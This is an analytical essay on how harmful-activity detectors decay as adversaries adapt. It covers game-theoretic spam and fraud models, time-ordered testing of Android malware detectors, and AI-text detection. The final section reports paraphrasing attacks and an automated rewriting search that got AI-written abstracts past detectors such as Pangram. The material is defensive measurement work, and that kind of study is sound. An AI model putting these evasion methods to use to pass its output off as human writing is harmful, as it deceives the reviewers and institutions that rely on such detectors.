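In Dalvi and colleagues' game, a spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one unit for each word added to it. The filter is a naive Bayes model, which adds up how strongly each word points towards spam. The spammer looks for the fewest added words that bring the total below the threshold, and sends the original message if that would take more than 20 words.

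They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481. A second filter, which took into account the spammer's costs and the chance that an innocent-looking message was disguised spam, missed 93. Adding words therefore made the original filter outdated, but the words in the messages still separated spam from legitimate mail.

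Swapping words for synonyms did more lasting damage. The ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages, and the adversary-aware filter still missed 164. The swaps may have made some spam inherently harder to tell from legitimate mail, but the aware filter also relies on approximations that could explain some of its misses.

The aware filter is built with exact knowledge of what the spammer can do and how much effort each change takes, which few operators have. It also faces a spammer who is responding to the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance in the word-adding game kept swinging between two levels. Spammers added the words that looked most innocent, so the filter stopped treating those words as signs of innocence. The spammers then dropped them, and the words became signs of innocence again. A signal that looks lost in one round may therefore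 recover once adversaries stop faking it, and a single measurement can find it at its strongest or its weakest.

### Setting the rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) examines how an operator should choose a rule if it has to publish the rule and everyone else can then respond. In the paper's model, acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so people change their data only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2 units.

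For a broad class of cost functions, the operator's best response is to rank cases by how expensive their position is to reach, and to raise the threshold by the amount people would pay to pass it. Suppose that keeping an account alive costs a fraudster $1 a day and that passing as an established user is worth $40 to them. If the service trusts accounts older than 30 days, a fraudster with a 10-day-old account waits three weeks and passes. If it trusts only accounts older than 50 days, the wait costs more than $40 and the fraudster gives up.

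Honest users whose accounts are between 30 and 50 days old also fall below the higher threshold. In the model, they too are willing to make the effort to meet it, so the rule still classifies them correctly. On a real monitoring system, most legitimate users don't know the rule exists, so the service would flag those below the threshold. The result therefore suits school admissions, one of the paper's examples, better than fraud detection.

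Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They scored each of 15 features by how much changing it would burden a spammer. Writing more words or using more capital letters scored 0.1 per standard deviation, while gaining followers or removing web addresses and phone numbers scored 1. A spammer limited to a total of 2 could thus move the word count by 20 standard deviations but the number of followers by only 2. Their classifier did better than a standard one even with a small amount of simulated gaming, and even when the scores it assumed were somewhat wrong. The scores were guesses, which the paper calls "rather arbitrary".

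### Ranking signals by their value after adaptation

If costs matter this much, an operator choosing between signals should compare how well each will separate harmful from legitimate activity after adversaries have responded. Suppose a fraudster can shift a signal towards the legitimate mean by s standard deviations. The shift brings in 3.5s because more of the fraud gets through. It costs ks²/2, where k is higher for signals that are more expensive to shift, so each further step costs more than the last. The profit, 3.5s − ks²/2, is highest at s = 3.5/k, where the gain from a small further shift equals its cost.

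Signal A starts with a d′ of 4 and is easy to change (k = 1). Signal B starts with a d′ of 2 but is hard to change (k = 10).

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| d′ at the start | 4 | 2 |
| AUROC at the start | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Shift that pays best, in standard deviations | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| d′ after adaptation | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| AUROC after adaptation | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Harmful accounts flagged at the start (of 1,000) | 819 | 138 |
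| Harmful accounts flagged after adaptation | 5 | 75 |

In the last two rows, the false positive rate is fixed at 0.1%. A test on historical data would strongly favour A, but after adaptation B catches fifteen times as many fraudsters as A. Using both signals hardly helps, because even if they are independent, their combined d′ falls from 4.5 to 1.7, barely more than B's alone.

The ranking depends on how much the fraudster stands to gain. A would remain the better signal if each standard deviation were worth less than about 2.2 to the fraudster, instead of 3.5. A constant gain per standard deviation is also a simplification, because the fraudster's aim is to get under a threshold. If an account that escapes is worth V and the service holds its false positive rate at 0.1%, the fraudster's profit is VΦ(3.09 − d′ + s) − ks²/2, where d′ is the starting value. With V = 10, A is still slightly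 better after adaptation, with a d′ of 1.94 against 1.82 for the other signal. With V = 20, A is worse, at 1.55 against 1.70. A signal that works well against petty fraud may therefore be the wrong one to rely on where accounts are worth more.

*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) proposes choosing signals by their value at equilibrium, the point where neither side gains by changing its strategy. In the paper's game, the adversary moves first, choosing the change that benefits it most given that the operator will then retrain the same type of detector on the altered data. One simulation compares three signals, each with a standard deviation of 1 among both harmful and legitimate cases. The starting errors below follow from the distances between the means, and the errors assume that half of all cases are harmful.

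| Distance between means | Profit lost per unit of change | Lowest error at the start | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 45% | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 23% |

The signal with the most separability at the start ends up with the least, because adversaries can change it without effort. The signal that is hardest to change keeps all of its separability, but still ends up with less than the middle signal, which had more to begin with. An operator who chose signals only by their initial separability, or only by how hard they are to change, would not have picked the best one.

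A larger simulation with five signals also found that the combinations with the lowest error at first may not have the lowest error after adversaries adapt. One pair had an initial error of 2.3%, the second lowest of the ten possible pairs. After adaptation, its error was 29.7%, about what a detector would get by flagging nobody, since 30% of the cases were harmful. The pair with the lowest error after adaptation went from 7.7% to 12.5%. The simulation used an approximate method to find the adversary's strategy because an exact search over many signals takes too long.

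They also applied the method to 5,850 applications from Lending Club, an online lender, split about equally into good and bad. A naive Bayes classifier was right 89.95% of the time on the original data. If applicants could change any of their details for free, its accuracy fell to about 61%. If improving any of five financial details, such as the credit score or the card balance, cost $500 per level, accuracy fell to 72.28%. Costs between $300 and $600 gave similar results.

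The starting accuracy was probably inflated, which would make the fall look larger. Many of the bad cases were applications that the lender had removed for various reasons, and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues made them look worse before training, for instance by cutting the applicants' income to a third. The comparison between free and costly changes is more informative, since both start from the same data.

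### When both sides randomise

Adversaries have a reason to stay just below a fixed threshold, and if they all do, the operator will want to lower it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which both sides move at the same time and know each other's payoffs. In most cases no pair of fixed strategies is stable. In equilibrium, the operator draws its threshold at random from a range, and the attacker also chooses the intensity of the attack at random.

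Let p be the base rate, F the cost of a false alarm and D the amount that an attacker loses, and the operator gains, when the operator detects an attack. P(x) and Q(x) are again the probabilities that legitimate and harmful activity show the value x. Flagging a value x brings the operator an expected gain of p·D·Q(x) and an expected cost of (1 − p)·F·P(x). If the gain were larger, the operator would always flag x and attackers would avoid it. If it were smaller, the operator would never flag x and attackers would crowd into it. At equilibrium the two are equal over most of the range that attackers use, which gives

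Q(x) = ((1 − p)/p) · (F/D) · P(x).

Within that range, attackers copy the shape of the legitimate distribution, so the exact value of the signal does not help tell the groups apart. But they copy only the most profitable part of the distribution. In the paper's numerical example, one user in five is an attacker, F is 140 and D is 120. Normal users access a target 20 times on average, out of at most 100, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. The formula makes most values in the attackers' range 4.7 times as likely for an attacker as for a normal user. The attackers' probabilities must add up to 1, so their range covers only the upper part of the normal range, from 23 accesses upwards. About 26% of normal users also fall in that part, so TV is still 0.74 after both sides have fully adapted.

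Under the same formula, attackers can be more conspicuous on services where harm is rare, because the operator would have to flag too many innocent people to catch them. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the other numbers unchanged, attackers make 33 accesses or more, a level that only about 0.2% of normal users reach. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues similarly find in their game that when false alarms carry a heavy penalty, the detector lets more through and the adversary hardly needs to change. A signal may therefore stay separable for years because the operator rarely acts on it, in which case its record would be a poor guide to what happens after the threshold is tightened.

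Dritsoula and colleagues assume that attackers keep the proceeds of an attack even if the operator detects it. This is reasonable for a malicious app that has already collected its users' data but, as they point out, not for a spam filter, where a blocked message earns nothing. They also assume that the loss from detection is the same for every attack, which would be wrong wherever more serious offences carry larger penalties.

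### Whether separability must fall to zero

In these models, adversaries do not always end up looking exactly like legitimate users. In the two-signal example, d′ reaches zero only if the best shift is at least as large as the starting gap. This happens for signal A once a standard deviation is worth 4 to the fraudster, but for signal B only once it is worth 20. Between those values, signal B still helps separate fraudsters from legitimate users, while signal A no longer does.

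The main reason for a floor is that imitating legitimate activity reduces the adversary's profit. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of malicious software that sends spam from other people's computers. Its author can avoid detection by cutting the number of e-mails per day to almost nothing, but then earns almost nothing. The author therefore settles on the most profitable number that escapes detection, and the operator can't lower the threshold further without flagging too many clean machines. Similarly, a spammer could send a genuine call for papers from an academic journal, which would be very hard to recognise as spam but wouldn't sell anything.

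Some harmful acts also have a component that the adversary can't drop. Hardt and colleagues mention spam that exists to spread a link to malicious software. The link can take many forms, so a detector that looks for particular addresses will go out of date, but every such message has to lead the reader somewhere harmful. This limits how closely the spam can resemble legitimate messages, but it helps the operator only to the extent that they can observe where the message leads.

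Operators can easily overestimate the adversary's costs and so set the floor too high. Most models add up a separate cost for each feature that the adversary changes. Li and Vorobeychik point out that adversaries can often get the same effect with a substitute, such as "cash" for "money", a misspelt word that people still understand, or a different command that copies the same file. When they allowed such substitutions in a simulation on Enron e-mails, evasion cost much less than the usual model implied, and the difference grew with the number of substitutes for each feature. New tools can also lower costs. If software halved the cost of changing either signal in the example above, B's d′ would fall to 1.3 and A's to zero.

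Separability may also stop falling before it reaches zero but still be too low to use. In another of the simulations by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail initially have a certain feature. The spammer hides the feature until only 15% of spam has it. The two groups still differ, with a TV of 0.05, but the spammer has no reason to go further because, given the penalty for false alarms, the filter's best policy is already to let everything through. A difference this small is useful mainly if the service can combine many independent observations of the same account.

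Separability is lost completely in the models where adversaries can match the legitimate distribution exactly and with little effort. The free signal in the three-signal table keeps some separability only because the adversary has to multiply all its values by the same number. Lowering the mean from 4 to 1 that way would also shrink the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25, and a retrained detector could pick out the narrow cluster. In a case where multiplying by 0.6 reproduced the legitimate distribution exactly, the adversary chose that number and the detector passed everything. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also show that adding more independent yes-or-no signals doesn't rule out a perfect match, because the adversary only has to hide each one often enough. If 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail contain a link, removing it from seven-eighths of the spam that has one makes the shares equal.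 More signals can make this harder, but if hiding them takes almost no effort, all the signals fail together.

Complete loss of separability is most plausible where harmful and legitimate users do the same thing for different reasons. Someone who forwards a payment may be laundering money or passing on a share of the rent. Someone who asks how a software flaw works may be an attacker or the person who has to fix it. The harmful user gives up nothing by imitating legitimate users, because the ordinary form of the act already serves the harmful purpose. The act itself may therefore never have distinguished the two groups.

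Even then, the adversary's purpose often shows in other behavior. The money launderer may forward payments for dozens of strangers, and the attacker may go on to use the flaw. A borrower who never meant to repay can fill in the same form as an honest one but will eventually miss payments. Adversaries can't easily avoid these traces without giving up what they want. But the traces may appear too late to prevent the harm, or only in data that another company holds. In those cases, a service that judges each act on its own as it happens should expect a floor at or near zero.

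## Tracking decay over time and finding its cause: the case of malware

Measuring how fast a real signal decays requires dated samples of harmful and legitimate activity from several years, and malware research has the best public samples. Most of the studies below use AndroZoo, a public archive of Android apps from Google Play and other app stores. It stores each app with a date and the verdicts of the many antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service.

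### Why random test splits hide decay

The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle the labelled samples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Ten-fold cross-validation does this ten times, so that each sample is tested once. Shuffling lets the detector train on samples that are newer than some of those it classifies, which no deployed detector can do. The test is therefore sound only if the data don't change over time.

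Malware makes the problem worse because it comes in families of near-copies. Suppose a new family with 20 variants appears in September. In ten-fold cross-validation, when one variant is in the test set, about 17 of the others are in the training set, so the detector will probably recognise it. A detector deployed in August would have been trained on none of them.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this decay on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malware. It scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. DREBIN, which weighs yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls, had an F1 of 0.91 with cross-validation, but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years. The F1 of MaMaDroid, which models the order in which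 an app calls functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of that paper, added two more years of data, for a total of 259,230 apps. DREBIN had an F1 of 0.85 with cross-validation and 0.47 when tested in time order. DeepDREBIN, a neural network that uses the same features, had 0.84 and 0.36.

### Rules for time-ordered tests

Pendlebury and colleagues give three rules for a test that resembles real use:

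1. Every training sample is older than every test sample.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the legitimate apps come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in the real world.

If the dates of malware and legitimate apps don't match, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they call functions that Android added recently. Mismatched dates raised DREBIN's time-ordered F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2018 experiments, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the larger data set. Because the error can go in either direction, readers can't correct for it by lowering the reported score.

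Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps range from 6% to about 19%, and both studies used 10%. When malware made up 90% of the training and test apps, DREBIN's F1 in the 2018 time-ordered test was 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 that a rule flagging every app would have scored. The share has to be realistic only in the test set, and operators can train on whatever mix works best.

### Area Under Time

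To follow a detector over time, Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test period into N slots, usually months, and compute a performance measure f separately in each. Area Under Time (AUT) is the area under the line that joins these values, scaled so that perfect performance throughout gives 1:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 has an AUT of 0.6, which is the mean of the averages of neighbouring months (0.8, 0.6 and 0.4). A detector with a steady F1 of 0.6 has the same AUT. An operator who retrains every two months would want the first detector, and one who can't retrain would probably want the second, so the monthly curve is worth keeping alongside the AUT.

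AUT can be computed for any performance measure. F1 includes precision, so it changes with the base rate. The experiments hold that rate near 10%, but a live service can't control it. An operator would do better to compute the AUT of recall at a fixed false positive rate.

The slots also need enough samples. Pendlebury and colleagues aim for at least 1,000 apps in each, but only about 100 of those are malware. A monthly recall of around 50% therefore has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small changes from month to month mean little.

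### Lucky dates and uneven collections

A test that follows all three rules still depends on where it splits the data. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, call this "temporal luck". The training year may happen to be unusually informative, or little may change in the year after it. Their remedy is to train on each year in turn, compute the AUT for the following year, and report the mean and standard deviation of the results, which they call the Average Area Under Time (A-AUT). On the same 259,230 apps, the F1 results were:

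| Training year and test year | DREBIN | DeepDREBIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| A-AUT (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |

Chow and colleagues conclude that DREBIN is slightly better on this data set and steadier. On APIGraph, another set of Android apps from the same years, DeepDREBIN scores higher, with 0.90 ± 0.03 against 0.88 ± 0.02 for DREBIN. With four splits and a difference of 0.02, neither data set clearly shows which detector is better. The spread is more useful to an operator than the ranking. DeepDREBIN's AUT in the year after training ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, so a single year's test is a poor guide to how long the next version will last.

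The way researchers collect apps can also produce what looks like decay. In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.78 when they trained and tested it on apps from Google Play, and 0.27 when they tested it on apps from other stores. They didn't order these apps by date, so ageing didn't cause the fall. If an archive's mix of app stores changes gradually, a detector's F1 could fall similarly over several years.

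Measured decay also depends on how malware is defined. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, which leaves out the less obvious cases and hid much of the decay in HCC, a more recent detector. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt the data set with a threshold of two engines and retested HCC, its AUT over the last 18 months of the test was 0.68 instead of 0.84.

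The dates assigned to apps can also be wrong. Attackers can easily change the creation date stored in an app, and old malware often circulates again years later. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date when an app store published the app, because that is when a detector would have encountered it.

### How fast malware detectors have decayed

Kan and colleagues trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and left them unchanged for four years. The table gives the AUT of F1 for each year.

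| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDREBIN | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The decline was uneven. DREBIN's AUT was 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017 and recovered to 0.46 by the third without retraining. It reached 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, then fell to 0.14 in the fourth. Changes in the mix of malware may explain some of these swings, since a frozen detector does better when familiar families return. An operator who saw only the recovery could have concluded that the decay was over.

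Detectors for other kinds of file decayed less. One for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for malicious PDF documents had 0.97, though that test covered only ten weeks. The Windows detector's F1 dropped at the start of 2018, at least partly because EMBER's creators had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 part of the data set.

More recent Android apps are no easier to classify. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used 159,839 apps, training detectors on those from 2021 and testing them on those from 2022 and 2023. Without updates, the best of three conventional detectors had an AUT of 0.64 with DREBIN's features. The best had only 0.34 with a compact set of 379 features designed to withstand deliberate evasion. The choice of features made more difference than several years of progress in detectors.

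In *Moirae*, Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) found a steep fall in detector performance over a longer period. They trained several older detectors on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 to 2021. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% in 2017 to 61.50% in 2021. The F1 of another, DroidEvolver, fell from 91.71% to 60.23%. About half of the apps in the data set were malware, so an accuracy of 61.50% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

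Zeng and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their own competing method, Moirae, which uses language models to examine what an app displays and does while it runs. CL-Malware is designed to keep learning from newly labelled apps, but in this comparison it apparently received none after 2016. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens to a detector that nobody maintains than of how CL-Malware would do in normal use.

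Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, although its recall fell to about 77% in 2021, partly because a two-minute run doesn't trigger every malicious behaviour. The comparison with older detectors probably makes Moirae look better than it is. Its language models are much newer than the test apps, and their training data may well include published descriptions of malware from those years, which would break the rule that training data must be older than test data. The test sets also seem to differ, because Moirae's accuracy, precision and recall for 2017 to 2021 are consistent with each other only if about a quarter of its test apps were malware, while the older detectors' figures imply about half. With a quarter malware, a detector that flags nothing would already be 75% accurate.

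### Drift alarms are weak predictors

Measuring recall every month takes fresh labels, which are expensive. It would be cheaper to monitor the data, or the rules a detector learns from them, and act only when they change. Kalný and colleagues tested this approach on the six largest malware families in EMBER2024, a data set of recent Windows programs. They trained a new decision tree on every two months of data and compared it with the previous tree, for instance by how much each feature's importance had changed. They then checked whether big changes came before drops in accuracy.

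The link was weak. For trees that separate a malware family from legitimate programs, the best measures had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the next change in accuracy, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. The correlations also differed widely between families. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for the family wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same reading would have been a good sign for one and a bad sign for the other. These individual correlations are imprecise because each family had few two-month windows. With two-week windows, the best average was only 0.11. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, when the trees had to tell one malware family from another, but most monitors have to separate harmful activity from legitimate activity.

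We would expect a weak correlation, because these measures capture how far the data move but not whether they cross the detector's boundary. Suppose the example service flags accounts that send more than 100 messages an hour. If fraudsters cut their rate from 200 messages an hour to 120, the data change a lot but recall stays the same. If they cut it from 105 to 95, the detector misses all of them even though the data hardly change.

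Alarms can still help to decide when to retrain. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, trained classifiers to tell pairs of Android malware families apart, using small batches in date order. The best classifier that was never retrained averaged 84% accuracy, and the best one retrained on every batch averaged 97%. A neural network retrained only after an alarm averaged about 95%, with less than half as much retraining.

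These figures are biased in favour of retraining. Each batch had only 30 training samples and 20 test samples from the changing family, too few to set any aside for tuning, so Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose each model's settings by its score on the test samples. The retrained models had this advantage in every batch, but the frozen model had it only in the first.

### Comparing a frozen detector with a refitted one

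Neither a falling AUT nor a drift alarm shows whether the detector is outdated or the signals have lost their separability. To find out, an operator can run the old detector and a newly trained one on the same new cases:

1. Keep a copy of the January detector, along with its recall on January cases that it did not train on.
2. Train a second detector of the same type on the same signals, using about as many labels, from September to November.
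3. Run both on December cases. Set each threshold so that both detectors flag the same share of legitimate cases as in January, say 1%.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Detector | Tested on | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| January detector | January | 80% |
| January detector, frozen | December | 35% |
| Refitted detector | December | 75% |

The frozen detector has lost 45 points of recall. Refitting restores 40 of them, so the detector lost those because it was outdated. Separability loss accounts for at most the other 5 points. The operator should retrain, and has little reason yet to look for new signals.

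The limit of 5 points depends on how far each detector falls short of the best performance the signals allow. If both fall short by the same amount, separability loss is exactly 5 points. Usually the refitted detector falls further short, because recent labels are scarce and its training data lacks malware families that first appeared in December, so the true loss is usually less than 5 points.

But if the refitted detector is a better model than the old one, the loss can be larger than the comparison shows. Suppose the January detector reached 80% recall when 90% was possible, and the refitted one, with a bigger model and more data, reaches 75% when 77% is possible. The recall possible with these signals has fallen 13 points, but the comparison shows a drop of only 5. An operator who wants to switch to a better model should therefore also train it on data from before January and use its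 January recall as the starting point. New signals also distort the comparison, because the recall of a refitted detector that uses them no longer shows how well the old signals work alone.

Comparing detectors at different false positive rates can also hide a loss. If the refitted detector had reached 75% recall by flagging 3% of legitimate cases, its recall at a 1% false positive rate would be about 59%, assuming that the scores of harmful and legitimate cases follow bell curves of equal width. The possible loss of separability would then be 21 points.

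The comparison needs equally accurate labels at both dates. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so labels for last month's apps contain more errors than labels for last year's. Malware wrongly labelled as legitimate in the training data makes the refitted detector worse and exaggerates separability loss. In the test data, the malware missed by the labels is probably the hardest to detect, so both detectors look better than they are. Harm that nobody ever notices causes a similar problem. Repeating the comparison once the labels have settled is a good check.

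Finally, the 5 points may be due to chance. With 500 malicious cases in January and another 500 in December, the difference between 80% and 75% has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 2,000 in each month, the margin is about 2.6 points. The 40 points from refitting are far larger than either margin.

### What retraining recovered in practice

Kan and colleagues' experiments allow a rough version of this comparison. Retraining the detectors every month on all the apps so far raised DREBIN's AUT over four years from 0.50 to 0.79 and DeepDREBIN's from 0.49 to 0.82. Both retrained detectors scored higher over the four years than the frozen ones did in their first three months (0.75 and 0.72). Most of the decay therefore came from outdated detectors, and the features still separated malware from legitimate apps. However, the training set had grown to more than four times its original size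 by the end, which may have hidden some loss of separability.

MaMaDroid is a less clear case. In the 2018 experiments, monthly retraining raised its AUT over two years from 0.32 to 0.68, while DREBIN's rose from 0.58 to 0.82 on the same apps. The order of function calls, which MaMaDroid relies on, may have lost some of its separability, or it may never have separated malware from legitimate apps as well as DREBIN's features did.

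Monthly retraining on all apps required labels for 201,490 of them, about 138 a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 a day by hand. Labelling only the 1% of apps that the detector classified with the least confidence, about 42 a month, still raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.63 and DeepDREBIN's to 0.65, nearly half of the improvement from full retraining. A few dozen well-chosen labels can therefore serve as a first test. If they restore much of the lost recall, the detector was outdated. If they don't, the operator needs more labels before concluding that the signal is gone.

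### Adversarial or natural drift

The comparison shows what happened to a signal but not why, because evasion and ordinary development can change the data in the same way. Archives such as AndroZoo contain both kinds of change, and they hold the apps and their dates but don't record which detectors each author was trying to evade.

Examining recall and the false positive rate separately helps identify part of the cause. The detector is frozen, so any change in its false positive rate must come from the legitimate apps. DREBIN's false positive rate rose from about 0.9% in the first two test years to about 2.2% in the last two, based on the error counts that Kan and colleagues report and assuming 10% malware throughout. Developers of legitimate apps have no reason to make them look malicious, so this rise came from natural drift or a change in what the archive collected.

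Over the same period, recall fell from about 48% to 26%. This fall alone would have lowered F1 from 0.62 to 0.39, while the rise in false positives alone would have lowered it to 0.57. Most of the decay therefore comes from changes in malware, where evasion is hardest to tell apart from ordinary development.

To distinguish adversarial drift from other drift, a service needs evidence that the change depends on the detector. It could get this by introducing a detector in stages. Suppose it blocks accounts in half of its regions and only records scores in the other half. If recall falls from 80% to 35% where the detector blocks accounts and to 70% where it doesn't, about 10 points of the fall have other causes and 35 are due to the detector. Part of the 35 may come from the removal of the most obvious accounts, so the service should look at newly opened accounts separately. The estimate also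 assumes that fraudsters in different regions don't share their methods. If they do, it understates the adversarial part. The experiment also requires the service to let known fraud continue in half of its regions.

Comparing signals takes less work. If the signals a detector uses lose separability soon after its launch, but similar signals it ignores do not, evasion is the likely cause. Timing also helps, because a new version of Android affects all developers at once, whereas an evasive change should follow a change in the detector. With malware, analysts can also inspect the program itself, and new packing around unchanged code suggests evasion.

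The cause of the decay affects what the operator should do next. Regular retraining may be enough for natural drift, but if people are responding to the detector, the operator may also need to harden it against evasion.

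## Testing the predictions on AI-written text

Comparing a frozen detector with a refitted one is easier on text than on malware, because researchers can have any language model write as much correctly labelled AI text as they need. AI-text detection also has a forecast to test. In 2023 some researchers predicted separability loss, not just outdated detectors, because they expected better language models to make AI text so similar to human text that detection would fail.

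In this section, AI text stands in for harmful activity and human text for legitimate activity. This is a simplification, since much AI writing is permitted.

### The 2023 forecast

The best-known version came from Sadasivan and colleagues, whose upper limit on the AUROC falls as TV falls. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) quotes their original claim that "the performance of even the best-possible detector decreases drastically" once models imitate people more closely. A later revision of Sadasivan's paper says only that more advanced models "can potentially lead to smaller TV distances". *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the forecast as a mathematical limit, in which the lowest possible error rises to one half as the AI distribution approaches the human one. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show whether real models are getting closer to the human distribution.

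Detectors were weak at the time. The news site Indicator cites a 2023 test of 14 tools that found them "neither accurate nor reliable". Sadasivan and colleagues showed that even detectors that did well on plain AI text missed much of it after another model paraphrased it several times. At a false positive rate of 1%, the recall of a trained detector from OpenAI fell from 100% to 60%. The recall of a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns a developer builds into a model's output, fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters thought 77% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

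One of their results does not fit the forecast well. After the AI text was paraphrased, the AUROC of DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training examples, fell from 0.965 to 0.252, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. The detector rated the paraphrased text as more human than real human text in about three out of four comparisons, so reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.748. The scores still separated the two kinds of text, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector assumed.

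### Retraining on each new model

If the forecast were right, detectors trained on each new model's own output should do worse with each generation. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran essentially this test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite each one. They then trained a separate detector for each version and set its threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

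The median recall was 99.9%. The newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, was among the harder ones to detect, but its own detector still caught 97.4% of its rewrites. The TV between human abstracts and Muse-Glimmer's rewrites is therefore at least about 0.96. After three years of better models, AI-rewritten abstracts were still almost as easy to tell from human ones.

Detectors without fresh training data did much worse on some new model versions. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on text from a company's earlier model versions, recall stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 new versions but was 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained only on GPT-4 text caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards.

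Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The two generations probably differ from human writing in different ways. If newer models were simply closer to human writing, we would expect a detector that can catch GPT-5.6 to catch GPT-4 easily. Word frequencies support this explanation, because the more the vocabulary of two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

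An operator doesn't know which model wrote a text, and checking for all of them at once leads to more errors. Running all 23 detectors on each text caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites, but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. With stricter thresholds, the 23 separate detectors matched that 0.8% false positive rate and had a median recall of 99.3%, though they still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The signal therefore remains strong for most models even when the source is unknown.

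### A fixed detector against new and rewritten text

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, studied both deliberate evasion and new models. They used research paper abstracts from 2010 to 2025 and AI versions of them from 11 language models. Their own detectors classified one sentence at a time. When they trained and tested a detector on the same model's output, recall and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of human text correctly identified as human) almost always exceeded 89%. They describe human and AI text as almost perfectly separable given such training data. A balanced accuracy of 89% falls short of that description, but it already implies a TV of at least 0.78 for single sentences, and an abstract contains several sentences.

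Ren and colleagues also tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on whole abstracts. Institutions already act on the results of such tools. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 a leading computer science conference screened one of its tracks with a commercial detector and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. Pangram caught 96.0% of abstracts that an open OpenAI model had rewritten in an ordinary way, but only 27.0% of rewrites that Ren and colleagues produced with an automated search designed to get past it. Both figures count a verdict of "AI-assisted" as half a detection. The balanced accuracies, 98% and 63.5%, imply that Pangram flagged practically no human abstracts in either test, so the whole drop in accuracy came from missing AI-rewritten abstracts.

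Pangram also missed AI-written text when nobody was trying to evade it. When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34.0% of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. The company reported a recall of 99.5% on GPT 5.4 at about the same time. Ren and colleagues can't explain the gap, but suggest that their texts may have been a different length or unlike Pangram's training data. In May, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and released an update. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram's recall on GPT 5.4 then rose substantially. GPT 5.4's text had been distinguishable from human writing throughout, but the detector was outdated for about ten weeks.

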